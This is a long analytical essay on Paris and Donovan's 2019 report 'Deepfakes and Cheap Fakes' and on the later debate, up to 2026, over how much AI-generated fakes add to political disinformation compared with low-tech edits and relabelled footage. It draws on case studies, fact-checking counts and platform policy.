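# Paris and Donovan's "Deepfakes and Cheap Fakes" and the claim that low-tech manipulation matters most

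## What the 2019 report argued

The New York research institute Data & Society published *Deepfakes and Cheap Fakes*, a report by Britt Paris and Joan Donovan on deceptive audio and video, on 18 September 2019. A deepfake is audio, video or an image made or altered with machine learning, the kind of AI in which software learns patterns from examples. A cheap fake is a deceptive recording or image made with ordinary editing software or none, for instance by slowing a clip down or posting an old one under a new caption. Paris and Donovan argued that deceivers have never needed advanced tools, and that the damage a fake does depends on who interprets it and who spreads it. Other writers later used the contrast between the two kinds of fake to argue that people overstate the danger of AI disinformation, a stronger conclusion than the report supports.

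Paris and Donovan both came to the subject from the study of media manipulation. Donovan trained in sociology and science studies and led Data & Society's work on manipulation in 2017 and 2018, according to her profile there, *Joan Donovan*. She then directed a research project at Harvard. Paris had been a journalist. In *Britt Paris on media manipulation and the audiovisual fake*, a talk to journalists about the draft report, Paris (2018) traced her interest to earlier research on data about killings by police. That research left her asking what counts as evidence, in which settings, and who gets to collect it. Paris and Donovan call the struggle over such questions the "politics of evidence".

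*Deepfakes and Cheap Fakes* responded to a panic about faked video. In November 2017 a Reddit user called "deepfakes" began posting pornographic videos altered to show the faces of famous actresses, and his username became the name for such videos. Within two years journalists were predicting an "information apocalypse" in which no recording could prove anything. Paris and Donovan open the report with that prediction and reply that the truth of audiovisual content "has never been stable".

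### Definitions and a spectrum

Paris and Donovan define a deepfake as a video altered through machine learning to "hybridize or generate human bodies and faces". This is narrower than today's usage, which includes cloned voices and wholly invented scenes. Their cheap fakes are everything else, including Photoshop work, lookalike actors, footage sped up or slowed down, and recontextualisation, which means presenting genuine footage as showing a different event, time or place. The definitions sort fakes by technique, not by the maker's intent or the effect on viewers. Because deepfakes are a single family of methods and cheap fakes include all the others, any count comparing the two heavily favours cheap fakes from the start.

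The term "cheap fakes" was in use before the report, although Data & Society credits Paris and Donovan with coining it. Four months earlier, Chesney, Citron and Jurecic mentioned in *About That Pelosi Video* (May 2019) that people sometimes called crude forgeries "cheapfakes or shallowfakes". Paris and Donovan used the term in a Slate article that June. ArtsJournal's *Worried About DeepFakes?* (2019) reproduces the article's main point, that a recording can endanger society even if no AI was used to make it. The report gave the term a definition and a wide readership.

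Paris and Donovan's diagram arranges the techniques along a line. From left to right, the fakes become less technically sophisticated and easier for the wider public to produce.

Experimental machine learning is at the left end of the spectrum. The report's examples include a fake video of Mark Zuckerberg that the artists Bill Posters and Daniel Howe made with the Israeli startup CannyAI. Amateur face swaps need simpler tools. In a newspaper article published two days after the report, *The deeper danger of deepfakes*, Paris (2019) described people combining a free program, FakeApp, with consumer editing software such as Adobe After Effects, mostly to forge pornography. Photoshop is enough for still pictures. Paris cites Noelle Martin, an Australian who at 17 found her face on pornographic images and was then harassed by strangers. Lookalikes require no image editing, only an actor who resembles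 the target, and Paris reports that people have used them to make sexual footage that appears to show female politicians and activists.

Changing a video's speed is closer to the easy end of the spectrum. In November 2018 the White House press secretary, Sarah Sanders, posted a clip in which the CNN reporter Jim Acosta seemed to strike the arm of an intern who was reaching for his microphone. Paris traced the clip to C-SPAN footage that a conservative site, For America, had turned into an animated GIF. Paul Joseph Watson of the conspiracy site Infowars then edited the GIF back into the C-SPAN stream, and Sanders posted the result about ten hours after the press conference, as the White House withdrew Acosta's press pass. Chesney and colleagues describe the key moment as sped up, but Paris thought the conversion to GIF had dropped frames, which made the movement look choppier and more forceful.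 If she was right, the file conversion accidentally caused much of the distortion, and someone with a motive added to it.

At the right end of the spectrum, the only manipulation is a false caption. This kind of recontextualisation takes no technical skill, so it "has a very low barrier to entry", as Paris told Associations Now's *Tech Memo* (2020).

### The Pelosi video

The best-known cheap fake of the period appeared between Paris's talk and the finished report. On 22 May 2019 Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, spoke at the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank. Eurozine's *Lies, fakes and deep fakes* notes that she stumbled over a few syllables in the real speech. Someone then slowed the footage, which made her sound drunk. Media Nation's *Remember that 'drunk Pelosi' video* gives the altered speed as 75 per cent of the original.

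The manipulation was exposed almost at once. On 23 May Axios' *Altered Pelosi video spreading on social media* (2019) quoted Hany Farid, a digital forensics specialist at Berkeley, who had "no question" that someone had slowed the clip. News organisations had the same speech at its normal speed, so anyone could compare the two, but this made little difference. Chesney and colleagues record that the Washington Post had published its warning hours before Rudy Giuliani, Donald Trump's lawyer, tweeted a link and asked what was wrong with Pelosi. Giuliani later deleted the tweet. Trump posted a different clip that evening, from a Fox programme, in which choppy cuts made Pelosi appear to stammer. Accounts of the affair often treat the two clips as one.

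YouTube took the slowed video down. Facebook left it up, recommended it less often, and attached a notice that outside fact-checkers had found it misleading. Monika Bickert, a Facebook vice-president, defended the decision by saying that people should choose for themselves what to believe.

MIT's *Slowing down footage*, a page from an exhibition on deepfakes, lists 2.2 million "likes" for the video within 48 hours, almost certainly a mistake for views. TribLive reported more than 2 million Facebook views for May, and Chesney and colleagues wrote on 29 May of "millions of views". A view is much weaker evidence of influence than a like, since nobody knows how many viewers believed the video and some watched because of the scandal. Chesney and colleagues also cite Biz Stone, a co-founder of Twitter, as saying that only 300 people on Twitter had watched the video before news outlets began to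 report on it. If Stone's figure is right, news coverage greatly increased the video's audience there, which fits Paris and Donovan's emphasis on distribution.

The episode also exposed a gap in platform rules. In January 2020 Facebook announced a policy against deepfakes, which applied only to videos manipulated with AI. At a congressional hearing that week, the subcommittee's chair, Jan Schakowsky, objected that the policy would have done nothing to stop the Pelosi video, which had only been slowed down (House Committee on Energy and Commerce, *Americans at Risk*, 2021).

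### Kidnapping rumours in rural India

Pelosi's reputation suffered, but the report's other telling case involved physical violence. Paris and Donovan describe a video used to support false claims of child kidnapping in rural India. The footage was real, but the manipulators gave the wrong time and the wrong event for it, and violence followed. Paris and Donovan note that nearly anyone could do the same, and that forensic examination helps even less than usual because there are "no pixels out of order".

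Forensic tools look for traces that editing leaves in a file. Genuine footage under a false caption has no such traces, so no forensic tool, not even a perfect deepfake detector, will flag it. To expose it, someone has to find where the footage first appeared, which takes time and usually some knowledge of the place. Rumours about kidnappers can reach a village well before anyone has traced the footage.

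*India is teeming with cheapfakes, deepfakes could make it worse*, by the Indian fact-checking organisation BOOM, describes a clip that fed such rumours in 2017. It came from a Pakistani public-awareness advertisement about missing children, which someone passed off as security camera footage. The deceivers had edited the advertisement as well as relabelling it, so the category of untouched recordings is less clear in practice than on a diagram. Any phone owner could have made the edits. Neither account can establish how much of the violence the footage caused, and how much would have come from the rumour alone.

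### How a recording becomes evidence

Paris and Donovan care more about the historical argument behind their cases than about any particular forgery. They start from the premise that a recording proves nothing by itself. "Media requires social work for it to be considered as evidence," they write. Somebody must vouch for where the recording came from, explain what it shows, and persuade a court, a newsroom or a public to accept that explanation.

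Paris illustrated this in her talk with the beating of Rodney King by Los Angeles police officers in 1991. The jury was shown a video of the beating as evidence of excessive force. The defence played it in slow motion, which made King's involuntary movements under the blows look to some like attempts to get up, and asked the officers at each point whether he was complying with the order to stay down. A juror who had found the officers not guilty said afterwards that the slow version "made all the difference". Someone later used the same technique on a video of Pelosi, but the lawyers applied it in open court, to a genuine recording, before people who knew what they were watching.

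Paris and Donovan conclude that whoever has the authority to interpret recordings gains influence over what a society takes to be true, and that experts who serve the powerful strengthen them, whatever the camera recorded. New media reopen the question of who has this authority. Photography and film each went through a cycle of "hype, panic, and closure". Closure is a term from the sociology of technology for the point at which a dispute settles and one group's answer becomes the normal one. Paris and Donovan see social media going through the same cycle faster. Institutions then step in to redraw the rules of evidence, and a small number of experts may gain legal, economic or cultural power as a result, so on this view a badly designed defence against deepfakes is itself dangerous.

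The people harmed are those who cannot contest what others present as evidence about them. The report names women, people of colour and LGBTQ people. In *The deeper danger of deepfakes*, Paris adds that in 2016 President Rodrigo Duterte's legal counsel used a faked sex video of the Philippine senator Leila de Lima as evidence to justify her imprisonment. A head of government with a film crew following him can answer a forgery within the hour, but Martin was a schoolgirl, and de Lima would have had to answer in a forum her accusers controlled.

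After the King trial, it is hard to dispute that people have to accept a recording before it can work as evidence, and that some have more say in this than others. But the further claim that truth itself is "socially, politically, and culturally determined" fits poorly with the report's own examples. The Pelosi video was deceptive because it misrepresented how fast she had actually spoken, and journalists could show this by playing the original. The report's history also overlooks that a wholly AI-generated scene has no original to compare it with, whereas most cheap fakes, as Chesney and colleagues observe, are easy to debunk in principle when authentic copies of the event exist.

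### Remedies

If harm comes from how society handles recordings, detection software cannot cure it. *Deepfakes and Cheap Fakes* ends by calling for combined technical and social measures, action on structural inequality, and a say in public media systems for the groups most exposed to manipulation. Paris and Donovan want the authority to interpret evidence to be spread among those communities rather than held by a few specialists. These proposals are more a general direction than a detailed programme, and the particulars have to be found in what the two wrote and said elsewhere.

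In her 2018 talk, Paris opposed schemes to verify everything online because people would lose privacy and the data would go to those who already hold power. She preferred more human content moderators, with better pay and standing, who can bring social context to a decision. In her newspaper article, she calls for legal liability for platforms that spread defamatory content and for stricter procedures to remove or label it, although she also calls labelling insufficient. Donovan focused on reach. In written testimony for the January 2020 hearing, *Statement of Joan Donovan, PhD*, Donovan (2019) urged Congress to treat platforms' power to amplify as an issue separate from content. A rule about amplification would apply to both slowed videos and deepfakes.

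### How far the claims go

"Deepfakes and Cheap Fakes" states outright that deception does not require advanced technology. According to the publisher's summary, successful deception "has never necessarily required" it. Examples are enough to prove this claim, and the Pelosi and Indian videos provide them.

The report does not rank cheap fakes and deepfakes by harm. It says that both can blur the line between expression and evidence, and that both can influence the politics of evidence. Paris had gone a little further in 2018, when she called the broad class of manipulated video "equally laden with risk". Donovan went further than that, telling Congress that she and Paris considered cheap fakes "a wider threat". Her example was a clip of Joe Biden that someone had cut so that he seemed to endorse a white supremacist talking point. Platforms declined to remove it because the footage was unaltered,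 and millions watched it. "Wider" could mean more common, more harmful or harder to police, and the Biden clip mainly supports the last of these. In the same testimony, Donovan called deepfakes "an immediate identity threat", cited a finding that 96 per cent of them were pornography, mostly targeting women, and conceded that nobody knows the true costs of misinformation.

Paris and Donovan do not measure prevalence, the share of some body of content that each kind of fake makes up. Paris told an audience in 2018 that she had collected about 50 examples over a year, chosen as ideal cases, and sorted them into a typology. This is a reasonable way to find out how manipulation works, but it cannot show how often each technique occurs, because the researcher decides what goes into the collection.

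The report's argument rests mainly on the claim that harm depends on social context and distribution. The examples of King's jurors, the Pelosi clip's audience and the villagers in India all support this claim, but it is compatible with technique mattering too. A fake needs someone able to make it, a channel to distribute it and an audience willing to believe it, so a change in what people can easily make could alter the total harm even if channels and audiences stayed the same.

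The argument about who can make deepfakes was the part most tied to its date. "Deepfakes and Cheap Fakes" describes the deepfake process as the most dependent on computing power and "the least publicly accessible means of creating deceptive media". Paris was not wholly consistent about this, since her newspaper article of the same week described amateurs using deepfake technology "easily". The two statements are compatible if the first is read as a comparison, because a face swap in FakeApp was simple next to a film studio's methods but laborious next to typing a false caption. The report's spectrum depends on that comparison, because it assumes that fewer people can make a fake when the technology behind it is more sophisticated. Since the cost of AI fakes fell, software has done the difficult part, and a person with no skill can produce fakes from the most technically sophisticated end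 of the spectrum. This doesn't undermine the claim that deception never needed such tools, but any claim that cheap fakes matter more because more people can make them needs a new argument.

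## The case that AI adds little to political disinformation

Tim Hwang, then a research fellow at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, made an early version of this case in a July 2020 report. He asked why a disinformation campaign would choose deepfakes over cruder fakes that are "sometimes equally as effective". His premise was that "propagandists are pragmatists", a phrase The New Atlantis later quoted. They have budgets and deadlines, so they use the cheapest tool that does the job. In 2020 that was seldom a deepfake, because a tailored one took time to train, needed suitable data on the target and might help investigators trace its maker.

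Hwang expected crude deepfakes to become easier to make and detection software to stop most of them, but he thought tailored deepfakes by skilled operators would be the greater threat in the long run. The New Atlantis concluded more firmly from his phrase that synthetic media was "just not worth it to bad actors", who would have to buy thousands of dollars' worth of processors, hire engineers and spend weeks training models. Those costs have since fallen so far that a pragmatist might well choose AI. In January 2024 some New Hampshire voters received a robocall that used a clone of Joe Biden's voice, and the man who made the audio said it took him 20 minutes and cost $1, according to PolitiFact (2024).

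The 2020 US presidential election seemed to support Hwang's view. NPR's *Where Are The Deepfakes In This Presidential Election?* found few deepfakes during the campaign. One was a clip of Biden sticking out his tongue, which Trump tweeted. Hany Farid, the forensics specialist who had examined the Pelosi video, compared the deepfake to a bazooka and video splicing to a slingshot, and added that "the slingshot works". *Meme Warfare* (2021), an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, cited a viral video of a debate in which a crease in Biden's shirt looked like a wire.

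Deepfakes may have been scarce for other reasons, though. *Deepfakes and the 2020 US elections* lists four: more active social networks, new laws, the difficulty of getting access to AI, and a public that knew about the threat. Only the difficulty of access has much to do with Hwang's argument, and that difficulty has largely disappeared, so the 2024 elections were a better test.

### Seventy-eight cases

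In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2024), the Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined every case in WIRED magazine's catalogue of known uses of AI to make political content in elections around the world in 2024. They asked whether the maker of each meant to deceive, and then what a similar deception would have cost without AI.

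Kapoor and Narayanan found deceptive intent in 39 of the 78 cases. The other 39 included parodies, wrong answers from chatbots, and candidates who openly used AI to translate their speeches. In Venezuela, journalists used AI presenters to avoid government reprisals. Of 22 uses in campaigning, 19 seemed meant to improve the campaign's material. Kapoor and Narayanan first wrote that most of the uses were not deceptive, then corrected this to half. (Without four financial scams, 39 of 74 were not deceptive.) As they acknowledge, intent is only a rough guide to harm, since a chatbot's wrong answer to an election question misinforms a voter even if nobody intended to deceive.

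They estimated that hiring a Photoshop expert, a video editor or a voice actor to produce something similar would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars in each of the 39 deceptive cases. Trump, for example, had shared images suggesting that Taylor Swift and her fans supported him. Anyone could have pasted an endorsement onto a photograph of Swift, or handed out "Swifties for Trump" T-shirts at a rally and taken pictures, and two of the images were genuine photographs of a supporter. An impersonator could have made the Biden robocall, since it was a fixed recording. One video in WIRED's catalogue turned out to feature a hired actor and no AI.

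Kapoor and Narayanan reason that if deceivers could always afford cheap fakes, the cost of production never limited political misinformation. One limit is distribution, because generative AI makes content cheaper to create but not to distribute. The other is demand, or how much people want to believe and share false content. People look for material that fits their view of the world, so successful misinformation mostly reaches people who already agree with it. They are less sceptical of it and sometimes share it knowing it is false, while opponents will reject it however good it looks. Additional misinformation competes for the same attention, and its main consumers are a small group of partisans who already have plenty of it.

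This argument applies only to political misinformation. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that AI poses dangers elsewhere, including sexual images made without the subject's consent and the liar's dividend, the advantage dishonest people gain when they can plausibly dismiss genuine evidence as fake.

One weakness of the inference from 78 cases is that a catalogue of known AI fakes contains only those that somebody identified. It would omit a deepfake good enough to pass as genuine, which might also be the kind that a hired editor could not match for a few hundred dollars. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that the catalogue may have many gaps, but point out that other trackers are of similar size. The German Marshall Fund's list, which began in September 2023, has 133 entries. This is only mildly reassuring, because any list of known cases omits the fakes that nobody detected.

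The other weakness is that cost matters more at high volume. A few hundred dollars is trivial for one video, but a thousand videos at $300 each cost $300,000, compared with $1,000 at the Biden robocall's price of $1 each. Kapoor and Narayanan would answer that the thousand videos still compete for the same limited attention, which is plausible for a US presidential race. They say their account of demand may fit best where a close, polarised contest has already given voters all the misinformation they want. Their answer is less obviously true of a local election, or of a language in which few people were producing propaganda before.

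*Generative Propaganda* (2025), a study of India and Taiwan, supports Kapoor and Narayanan on deception but complicates their argument about volume. Indian creators mostly set out to persuade, and often made their use of AI obvious to reduce legal and reputational risk. People defending Taiwan against propaganda saw deception as one part of a broader effort to distort how common particular narratives appear online. AI helped propagandists work across languages and formats and escape detection by people and algorithms. Making a narrative look popular takes many items, so the cost of producing each one matters. Escaping detection also helps content circulate, so AI may ease distribution more than Kapoor and Narayanan allow.

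### Attention and "good enough" fakes

The fullest sceptical argument also came from the Knight Institute. In *Don't Panic (Yet)*, Simon and Altay (2025) break the fear of an AI misinformation flood into three steps. AI has to increase the production of misinformation more than that of reliable information, and the extra misinformation has to reach people and persuade them. They grant the first step for the sake of argument.

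Simon and Altay call the second step the main bottleneck. Voters have limited time, and during a campaign they already receive more messages than they can take in. More supply matters only if some demand is unmet or false content is scarce, and Simon and Altay think neither is true, since the internet is full of false content that hardly anyone sees. They allow that AI material could have more effect where little other information circulates, but they see no reason why it would do better there than authentic content.

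The case that AI adds little to political disinformation draws on decades of research into whether campaigns persuade voters. An analysis of 40 field experiments estimated that the average effect of campaign contact and advertising on Americans' choice of candidate in general elections was zero. In another experiment, about 1.7 million persuadable voters were shown an average of 754 political advertisements each over eight months, with minimal results. These studies make a large effect from fakes less likely but don't rule it out, because they tested ordinary campaigning, and a convincing forgery of a candidate taking a bribe might work differently.

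Simon and Altay also doubt that realism helps a deceiver much. Cheap fakes persist because they are "good enough" for an audience that wants support for a story and does not much mind how polished that support is. The source matters more than the polish. A poor phone video shared by the BBC will have far more impact than a sharp one shared by an ordinary user, because people trust the BBC to have checked it. Using AI to improve the picture hardly improves the reputation of whoever posts it. Paris and Donovan had made much the same point about who vouches for a recording.

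Simon and Altay concede in a footnote that AI fakes will replace some cheap fakes, since a convincing deepfake now takes minutes and many propagandists may see no reason to settle for crude work. Their main argument depends little on cheap fakes remaining more common. If AI fakes merely replaced crude ones in front of the same audience, Simon and Altay could still be right that AI had added little. A low share of AI fakes in 2024 does not prove them right either, because it may only reflect that year's tools and habits.

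Their conclusion is more cautious than the paper's title might suggest. They limit it to broadly democratic countries and say that much better data are needed. They also say the evidence rules out strong, measurable effects on elections but not subtle ones.

### How common AI fakes were

The most widely quoted count comes from the News Literacy Project, an American non-profit that teaches people how to judge news. Its staff began collecting viral falsehoods about the 2024 presidential election in July 2023. Their closing summary, *News literacy takeaways from the Misinformation Dashboard*, reports 941 items, 6 per cent of which involved AI. An interim count, *Track the trends*, had found AI in 45 of 672 items, or 7 per cent. Most of the 45 were invented pictures of Trump, Biden or Kamala Harris.

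Kapoor and Narayanan cite the same project for the claim that cheap fakes were seven times as common as AI content. The figure probably comes from a pre-election press release, the News Literacy Project's *Experts*, which classed about 44 per cent of the items as "tricks of context" and about 6 per cent as involving AI. The release noted that people sometimes call tricks of context "cheap fakes", but the category differs from Paris and Donovan's. It includes quotations taken out of context, which need no recording. It also leaves out doctored photographs, which the project's guide to the dashboard lists separately as "manipulated content" and which Paris and Donovan would certainly have counted. The staff also recorded the use of AI separately from the type of falsehood (News Literacy Project 2024), so an item could count towards both percentages. The figure is therefore good evidence that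 AI fakes were the minority, but it doesn't reliably show how much more common cheap fakes were.

The most common tactic in the collection, used in 147 cases, was to make a false claim without offering any evidence, which requires neither a deepfake nor a cheap fake. The staff also excluded false statements by the candidates, so the collection understates how much of the election's misinformation consisted of plain lies. The number of unsupported claims supports the sceptics better than the seven-to-one ratio does, because someone who can deceive people without evidence gains nothing from more convincing fakes.

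*Synthetic Politics* (2025) counted differently and found a much higher figure, with AI-generated images making up about 12 per cent of all images in posts on X about the 2024 US election. That figure counts obvious jokes and forgeries alike. A tenth of the users who shared AI images accounted for 80 per cent of them, which fits the idea that a small group produces and consumes most of this material.

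The most careful count comes from India. Chauchard and Garimella (2026), in *The hype versus the reality of generative AI in elections*, studied WhatsApp data donated by 3,547 people in nine districts of Uttar Pradesh around the 2024 general election. Software on the donors' phones removed identifying details and blurred faces. One AI model screened a random tenth of the 2.1 million images in the data, a second checked the images it flagged, and human reviewers then examined 3,158 images.

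The screening identified 0.7 per cent of the images as AI-generated. Chauchard and Garimella then estimated how many it had missed, which raised the figure to about 1.1 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval: 0.9 to 1.8). Two-thirds of the AI images they found were social pleasantries such as greetings and devotional pictures, and only 3.7 per cent were explicitly political. If the missed images were similar, about one image in 2,500 was both AI-generated and political. AI images were also less likely than others to carry WhatsApp's "forwarded many times" tag.

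However, the images that the screening missed may have differed from those it detected. The first model detected 98 per cent of test images from the generator Stable Diffusion XL, but only 49 per cent from the more photorealistic FLUX.1. Someone forging a news photograph would prefer the more realistic generator, so deceptive images may be over-represented among those missed. The count also includes only still images.

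In an earlier draft, *Generative AI and Political Discourse*, Garimella examined some 2,000 items that had gone viral in WhatsApp groups in rural India. He likewise found that very few were AI-generated, but those few included deceptive material, propaganda and political memes as well as inspirational messages. Most AI images in everyday chat may be harmless, while those that spread widely are less so. Indian parties did not ignore the technology. In *India's Experiments with AI in the 2024 Elections*, Gupta and Mathews (2024) report a projection that the parties would spend $50 million on AI content.

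Cheap fakes also outnumbered deepfakes in the Philippine midterms of May 2025. Gonzales and Chua (2025), in *AI fakery rises, but cheapfakes still rule the race*, examined 35 altered claims that partners in the fact-checking coalition Tsek.ph had identified during the campaign. They classed 24 as cheap fakes, which they call "shallowfakes", and 11 as likely deepfakes. In one cheap fake, editors turned a television host's endorsement of one Senate candidate into endorsements of 12 others. The deepfakes included scams that used the faces of newsreaders, so not all 11 were political. The ratio of about two to one is not comparable with the seven to one in the American collection, because Gonzales and Chua counted only altered material, which excludes the unsupported claims that make up much of that collection. Thirty-five cases are also too few to establish a trend.

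There seems to be no comparable public count yet for the November 2026 US midterms. The Express Tribune's *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns* quotes political strategists who found that AI videos were persuasive and saved time and money. This suggests that campaigns were adopting the tools, but not how much of the election's false content was made with them.

Even where the counts are sound, they don't explain why AI fakes were rare. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that deceivers had little need of AI. Daniel Schiff, a technology policy researcher at Purdue University, instead told PolitiFact that he thought the precautions had worked. Sixteen US states had passed laws on AI in elections, Meta required political advertisers to disclose it, and Meta and OpenAI said their tools had blocked hundreds of thousands of requests for images of leading politicians. Some of those requests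 must have been jokes, but so many are hard to reconcile with the view that nobody wanted AI images. Openly available models without such safeguards would remove this restraint.

### Rules that look for AI

If most deceptive media involves no AI, a rule that applies only to AI will miss most of it. Meta's manipulated media policy, announced in January 2020, applied only to AI. In February 2024 Meta's Oversight Board, an independent body whose decisions on individual posts bind the company, considered a video that the policy did not cover. The original footage, from October 2022, showed Biden placing an "I Voted" sticker above his adult granddaughter's chest, where she had told him to put it, and kissing her cheek. Someone looped the moment of contact so that he seemed to be groping her, and a Facebook user posted the loop with a caption calling him a paedophile.

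In *Altered Video of President Biden* (2024), the Oversight Board agreed with Meta that the post could stay up. Meta's policy covered only videos that were made with AI and showed people saying things they had not said. The looped video was edited without AI and showed Biden doing something rather than saying something. The Board also thought the editing was too obvious to mislead the average user. But it called the policy "incoherent" and saw no logic in a rule based on technique, since most phones can edit video and material altered without AI can be just as misleading. It recommended that Meta cover audio as well as video, actions as well as words, and every method of alteration, and that it label such content instead of removing it unless the content broke another rule.

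Meta promised to adopt all three changes, according to the Oversight Board's *Meta Makes Significant Changes to Manipulated Media Policy*, so the written rule no longer depends on AI. But Meta said it would apply a "made with AI" label when it detected signs of AI in an image or when users declared that they had used it, and neither test would catch a looped or slowed video. It is unclear whether Meta still applies the policy in this form at the end of 2026. American election law has the same gap. The American Prospect reports that more than two dozen states have passed laws on political deepfakes, most of which only require campaigns to disclose that they used AI.

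Rules aimed at AI have a practical advantage, because whether someone used AI is a narrower question than whether a video misleads. Simon and Altay worry that sweeping measures against misinformation could restrict legitimate speech, and a rule covering every deceptive edit would give platforms more chances to make that mistake. Labels reduce this risk, which is partly why the Board preferred them.

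Even the Board's broader rule would not cover recontextualisation, since it applies only to altered media. Meta left such cases to outside fact-checkers. In the Biden case, fact-checkers had already rated many posts containing the looped video, but their ratings applied to the video and caption together, so the same video with a new caption carried no warning.

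## The case that AI fakes are now a large part of the problem

In 2019 few people could make a deepfake, so Paris and Donovan put the technique at the inaccessible end of their spectrum. By 2024 a clone of Joe Biden's voice cost a dollar. Generative AI, meaning models that produce new text, images, audio or video from a prompt, now lets anyone who can type a description create an invented scene. The case against the sceptics starts from the fact that an AI fake is now often the cheap option.

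Kapoor and Narayanan answer that deceivers could always afford a comparable fake. That is a fair answer for a political campaign, but a much weaker one for people who make fakes to earn money. They could not pay an editor for every post, so without AI they would have to rely mainly on stolen and relabelled clips.

People seeking money from engagement are now a large source of AI fakes in Europe, according to *AI-generated disinformation is on the rise* (2026), a monthly brief from the European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO), an EU-funded body with a network of fact-checking organisations. The brief gives two main reasons why people spread such material: platforms pay for engagement, and polarisation helps extremist or hostile forces. Organised campaigns, including Russian war propaganda, also increasingly rely on AI because it allows "rapid and low-cost production of convincing fakes".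 EDMO's brief for the following month, *Crises in the USA, Venezuela, Greenland and Iran fuel disinformation in Europe* (2026), describes a network of TikTok accounts that the Spanish fact-checkers Maldita had exposed. The accounts made money from AI videos of protests in Iran, in Venezuela and in support of Palestine. This range of causes suggests that the accounts' owners had little interest in the causes themselves.

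AI also lets people make fakes without suitable existing footage. To relabel a clip, someone first has to find one that resembles the event. One AI fake of the farmers' protests showed a herd of bulls being driven at French police, and no archive is likely to hold a clip like that. After agents of ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency, killed Renee Nicole Good in Minneapolis in January 2026, people used AI to generate a face for the man who had shot her and to create false footage of the killing. Without AI, an editor could have put a false caption on a stranger's photograph, but could not have produced a scene that no camera had recorded.

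The sceptics reply that cheaper production does not guarantee attention, and most of this output probably does go unseen. But a business paid by engagement drops what fails to attract viewers, so accounts that keep posting have presumably found some audience. This does not show that the audience believes what it watches.

### What fact-checkers count

EDMO's network has the longest-running regular count of fact-checking articles about content made or altered with AI. Each month, its members in the EU and Norway report by questionnaire how many fact-checking articles they published and how many of those dealt with such content.

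| Month | Checks on AI content | All checks | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 210 | 1,722 | 12% |
| December 2025 | 252 | 1,605 | 16% |
| January 2026 | 325 | 1,633 | 20% |
| March 2026 | 338 | 1,690 | 20% |
| April 2026 | 236 | 1,644 | 14% |
| May 2026 | 175 | 1,558 | 11% |
| June 2026 | 210 | 1,361 | 15% |
| September 2026 | 235 | 1,525 | 15% |

The 12 per cent share in October 2025 was a record at the time. EDMO's *AI-generated disinformation hits a new record in October as information integrity crumbles* (2025) linked it to the year's new generative tools and predicted a further rise. The share did rise until March, but then fell for two months, and EDMO's *Hantavirus disinformation rekindles COVID and vaccines conspiracy theories* (2026) put May back at October's level. The share partly recovered in June, which EDMO's *FIFA World Cup 2026* (2026) attributes mainly to a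 fashion for AI videos of football fans, many of them sexualised. It dropped again in August, and the September figure in EDMO's *After Ceuta, disinformation fuels racism and religious intolerance* (2026) matched June's. So the share has not climbed steadily, but even its low point in May was close to October's record.

EDMO's *Orbán's fall sends shockwaves in disinformation's European ecosystem* (2026) offers two possible reasons for the spring decline, a lull in major crises and OpenAI's closure of Sora, its video-generating app. If losing one app reduced the number of AI fakes, then the supply of tools does limit what deceivers make, which Kapoor and Narayanan deny. But the news changed in the same weeks. The share of fact-checks about the war on Iran fell from 39 per cent in March to 11 per cent in April, so nobody can tell from these figures how much each cause contributed.

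Simon and Altay expect AI fakes to replace some crude ones. If they are right, other kinds of falsehood should have increased when AI fakes became scarcer in the spring. Between March and May, checks on AI content fell by 163, while all other checks rose by only 31. This suggests that some of the AI material added to the total rather than replacing other falsehoods, but the evidence is weak because two fewer organisations answered the questionnaire in May.

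These percentages describe the work of fact-checkers, who have few staff and choose what to check, presumably favouring claims that are spreading, look harmful and can be settled. An AI video with ten million views counts the same as one with ten thousand if each gets one article, but a story that crosses borders can count several times. For example, organisations in eight countries detected the false story that Hamburg had banned music lessons in its schools to please Muslims. The percentages also depend on the total number of checks. 210 checks on AI content were 12 per cent of October's output but 15 per cent of June's, because the network published fewer checks in June. The percentages don't contradict Chauchard and Garimella's estimate of about 1 per cent, which is a share of the images in WhatsApp data donated by Indian users, not of claims chosen by fact-checkers.

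The AI category also includes a good deal of trivia. EDMO calls much of it "AI slop", such as videos of animals rescuing babies. People share these fake videos as real, but the videos have little to do with the political deception that the sceptics are arguing about.

Even in January and March, four in five checks were not about AI. Many of these dealt with claims that need no recording, such as the story that Ukraine had been Europe's third-biggest market for Bentley cars, so they cannot all be counted as cheap fakes. The briefs do not count edited or relabelled footage separately, so it is unclear whether AI fakes already outnumber cheap fakes among the pictures and videos the network checks.

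A better measure would weigh each falsehood by its audience. The briefs include a rough substitute, a short list of the false stories that fact-checkers say circulated most widely. In October 2025 three of the four were AI-generated: pictures of Hurricane Melissa, videos of the theft at the Louvre, and an image of President Zelensky in platform shoes. AI accounted for an eighth of the checks that month but most of the biggest stories. Later lists are less clear-cut. EDMO describes three of January's four stories as "AI or out of context", because AI-generated pictures and mislabelled real ones of the same events spread together. In September only one of the five stories was purely AI-generated.

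### The war on Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and the fakes that followed show how AI and low-tech fakes work together. EDMO's *Disinformation about the US–Israel war on Iran* (2026) records 665 fact-checks about the war in March. During the twelve-day war of June 2025, 212 of 1,502 fact-checks were about the conflict. EDMO's *Israel-Iran war* (2025) presented that earlier war as the first in which AI content was the leading form of false news.

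Accounts on both sides posted AI videos. Pro-Iranian accounts exaggerated Iran's retaliation with invented scenes of strikes on Tel Aviv and of an Israeli battalion surrendering to Hezbollah. Pro-Israeli accounts mocked the Iranian army, and one set of images showed Iranian officials escaping in women's clothes. EDMO's *AI (and More) Shaping Gulf War Perceptions in Europe* (2026) reports that many other accounts took no side and posted whatever would earn money. People also passed off old, unrelated photographs as pictures of destruction in Tel Aviv, Dubai and Riyadh.

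AI accounted for at most about half of the checked falsehoods about the war. The brief does not give the number of AI fakes among the 665 war checks, but the network published only 338 checks on AI content that month, across all subjects. The share was probably lower than half, because AI fakes were also circulating about the Hungarian election.

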